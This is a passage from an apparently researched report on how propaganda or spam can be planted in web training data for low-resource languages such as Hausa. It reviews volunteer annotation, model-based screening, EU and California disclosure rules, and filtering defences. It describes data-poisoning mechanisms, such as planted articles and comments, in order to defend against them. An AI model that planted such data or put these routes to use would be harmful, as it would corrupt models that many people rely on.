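Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, tried to recruit such readers for FineWeb2. Volunteers rated how educational each page was and flagged pages that were malformed or in the wrong language. The resulting dataset's page, Hugging Face's *fineweb-c*, reports 58,188 annotations by 466 people. Of these, 34,571 came in during roughly the first two weeks, according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb2-C*. The company no longer actively runs the project, though people can still contribute.

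Volunteers annotated at least one page in 122 languages, according to Hugging Face's *FineWeb2-C Leaderboard*, and the dataset includes the 90 language-script pairs with ten or more annotations. Only 28 of these reached the target of 1,000 annotations.

| Language | Annotations | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1,000 | 38 |
| Middle High German | 1,000 | 1 |
| Kinyarwanda | 912 | 3 |
| Tigrinya | 745 | 6 |
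| Yoruba | 443 | 7 |
| Gujarati | 11 | 1 |
| Somali | 11 | 1 |
| Hausa, Swahili, Amharic | not in the dataset | not in the dataset |

Volunteers choose the languages they care about, which are not necessarily the ones with the most speakers. One volunteer contributed 4,614 annotations, nearly all in old or regional forms of German. In Kinyarwanda, one of the three annotators made 906 of the 912 annotations.

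In 26 of the 90 pairs, a single person did all the rating, so nobody can estimate what that person missed. If a developer trained a quality filter on those ratings, one stranger's judgement would decide which pages pass. Hugging Face also did not ask whether a page was true or who had published it. Those questions would have been much harder to answer, and the ratings were meant for quality filters.

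More readers exist. Masakhane, a volunteer network of researchers working on African languages, had produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages by 2020, with human evaluation for about a third of them. SEACrowd does comparable work on Southeast Asian languages. Members of such groups could check whether a Hausa corpus is in Hausa, but recognising propaganda also takes knowledge of local politics, so a journalist in Kano might be more useful for that than a computational linguist.

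### Models as readers

Current language models could read a whole small corpus cheaply, but there is little evidence of how well they would do it. Hugging Face says it needed volunteers because models can't label pages well in many languages, or because too little data exists to check the labels. Better models may label pages well, but there may still be too little data to check their labels.

Azime and colleagues' comparison in African languages and the language-identification test of GPT-5 both covered models from 2025, which are considerably weaker than today's, and neither tested them on finding propaganda.

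A model can be useful even if it makes many mistakes, provided that a person checks what it flags. Suppose a model flags 80% of planted documents and 5% of honest ones, which are invented figures. With 250 planted documents, the results would be:

| Honest documents | Planted documents flagged | Honest documents flagged | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 500 | 23 hours |
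| 428,373 (Amharic) | 200 | about 21,400 | 720 hours |

More than a quarter of the flagged documents in the smaller corpus are planted, compared with less than 1% in Amharic, where a tired reader could easily miss them. Screening would therefore help most in the smallest corpora if models could read those languages, but models are likely to be weakest in them.

A model may also have trained on the planted articles. If they are the only Hausa text about a clash in a village, it could treat their version as fact and flag an accurate article that contradicts them. A developer can test for this by planting a few hundred invented stories in a copy of the corpus and measuring how many the model flags. The test costs little, though fluent speakers would have to write or check the stories.

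### What closed laboratories must disclose

Outsiders can't sample a closed laboratory's corpus, so they depend on what it publishes. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. For models already on the market before that date, providers have until 2 August 2027.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format, which the Commission calls a "common minimal baseline". Providers describe their public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped text, they must name the top 10% of web domains by amount of content, though small companies can name fewer. The section on data processing covers copyright and the removal of illegal content, but not language identification or quality filters.

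A domain list would help with some threats. The Pravda network's English site, with about 40,000 pages in Common Crawl, would very probably be on it if a laboratory had scraped those pages, but a new Hausa site with 250 articles might not be. A comment on someone else's page would stay hidden because the list would include only the host site. The list also wouldn't show how many pages survived filtering.

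*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a January 2026 search for published summaries, which were scored on up to 242 points. The search found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The EU could not yet penalise companies for failing to publish a summary, so the search is a poor guide to what these companies have published since August.

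The Swiss model Apertus scored best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 got a D and an F. In response to the template's question about whether public data had been used, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

In the summary for Bielik, a Polish model, the developers used an optional comments field to mention that they had included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two minority languages of Poland. But Bielik is a further-trained version of a Mistral model, and Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from Mistral. Readers could therefore learn about the text that Bielik's developers added, but not about the much larger body of text used to train the Mistral model.

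Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before then (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is a small team for all the Act's rules on general-purpose models, let alone for checking providers' Hausa data.

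Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August. In November the Commission pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, but the reported questions were about safety incidents and how hard new models are to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare. The EU would need the same capacity to check training summaries, since each is the provider's own account.

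California has a similar law, AB 2013, whose first deadline was 1 January 2026. It requires a high-level summary of training datasets, including whether the developer cleaned or processed them, but no breakdown by language. Elon Musk's company xAI is fighting it in court. A federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

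Even if developers complied fully with both laws, outsiders could not tell how much Hausa text a frontier model was trained on or who wrote it.

### Repairs and the text they cost

Removing suspicious text can leave a small language with very little data. Filtering roughly halved MADLAD-400, from 7.8 billion documents to 4.0 billion, but it cut the median language from 27,000 documents to 1,700. Much of the removed text was junk, but Kudugunta and colleagues did not measure how much good text was lost with it.

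Graf and colleagues have not tested the defences they propose in any language. Giving less weight to sites that allow posting without an account could also reduce the weight of Wikipedia, a main source of text in many small languages. A developer would probably have to exempt it, including editions with a single active administrator. Developers could also use provenance to filter out state-controlled outlets. Judging by the shares Li and colleagues measured, this would remove almost no Hausa pages but about a tenth of Uyghur pages, possibly including Radio Free Asia's reporting.

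A developer could compare successive crawls of a page and hold back new comments for a few months to give moderators time to delete spam. The developer would lose no text permanently. But this method needs at least two captures of the same page, which Common Crawl may not have for poorly linked sites.

User comments are easier to deal with. Trafilatura, the program that extracts FineWeb2's text, can leave out the comments it recognises, and a developer could already try this in Hausa. Existing filters are no substitute, since in Graf's simulation 5.5% of pages with planted comments still passed them, compared with 7.2% of pages with genuine ones. Few of the crawled pages had comments, which suggests that little text would be lost. However, the share in small languages is unknown, and where most of the corpus is scripture, comments may be some of the only text that resembles how people talk.

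Reporting how well filters work in each language doesn't remove any text. Hartmann and colleagues recommend such reports for toxicity classifiers but don't estimate their cost. FineWeb2's audit of its word lists in Bavarian, Gilaki and Moroccan Arabic shows that these reports are possible in low-resource languages. A smaller version could cover many more languages. Checking 200 documents in each of the 203 language-script pairs that have at least 10,000 documents would cost about $27,000, at two minutes per document and $20 an hour. Each estimate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points.

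The reader should also check a sample of what the filter removed, which would double the work. Otherwise a filter that deletes nearly everything could get an excellent score. Anyone could do this now for FineWeb2, because Penedo and colleagues published the corpus both before and after filtering.

Developers could also take text only from hand-picked sites. EusCrawl did this for Basque, and the models trained on it did about as well as those trained on filtered Common Crawl, but the researchers did not test resistance to poisoning. Basque has established newspapers and a public broadcaster, whereas a list for Gilaki might contain only a few sites. Somebody also has to keep the list up to date, because an attacker could buy an expired domain that is still on it.

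A gentler option is to keep all the text but upsample only pages from listed sites. If the developer would otherwise repeat every document ten times, this would cut the total appearances of 250 planted documents in training from 2,500 to 250, as long as none came from a listed site. Unlisted honest sites would lose just as much weight, and in a language with few volunteers, most honest sites could be unlisted.
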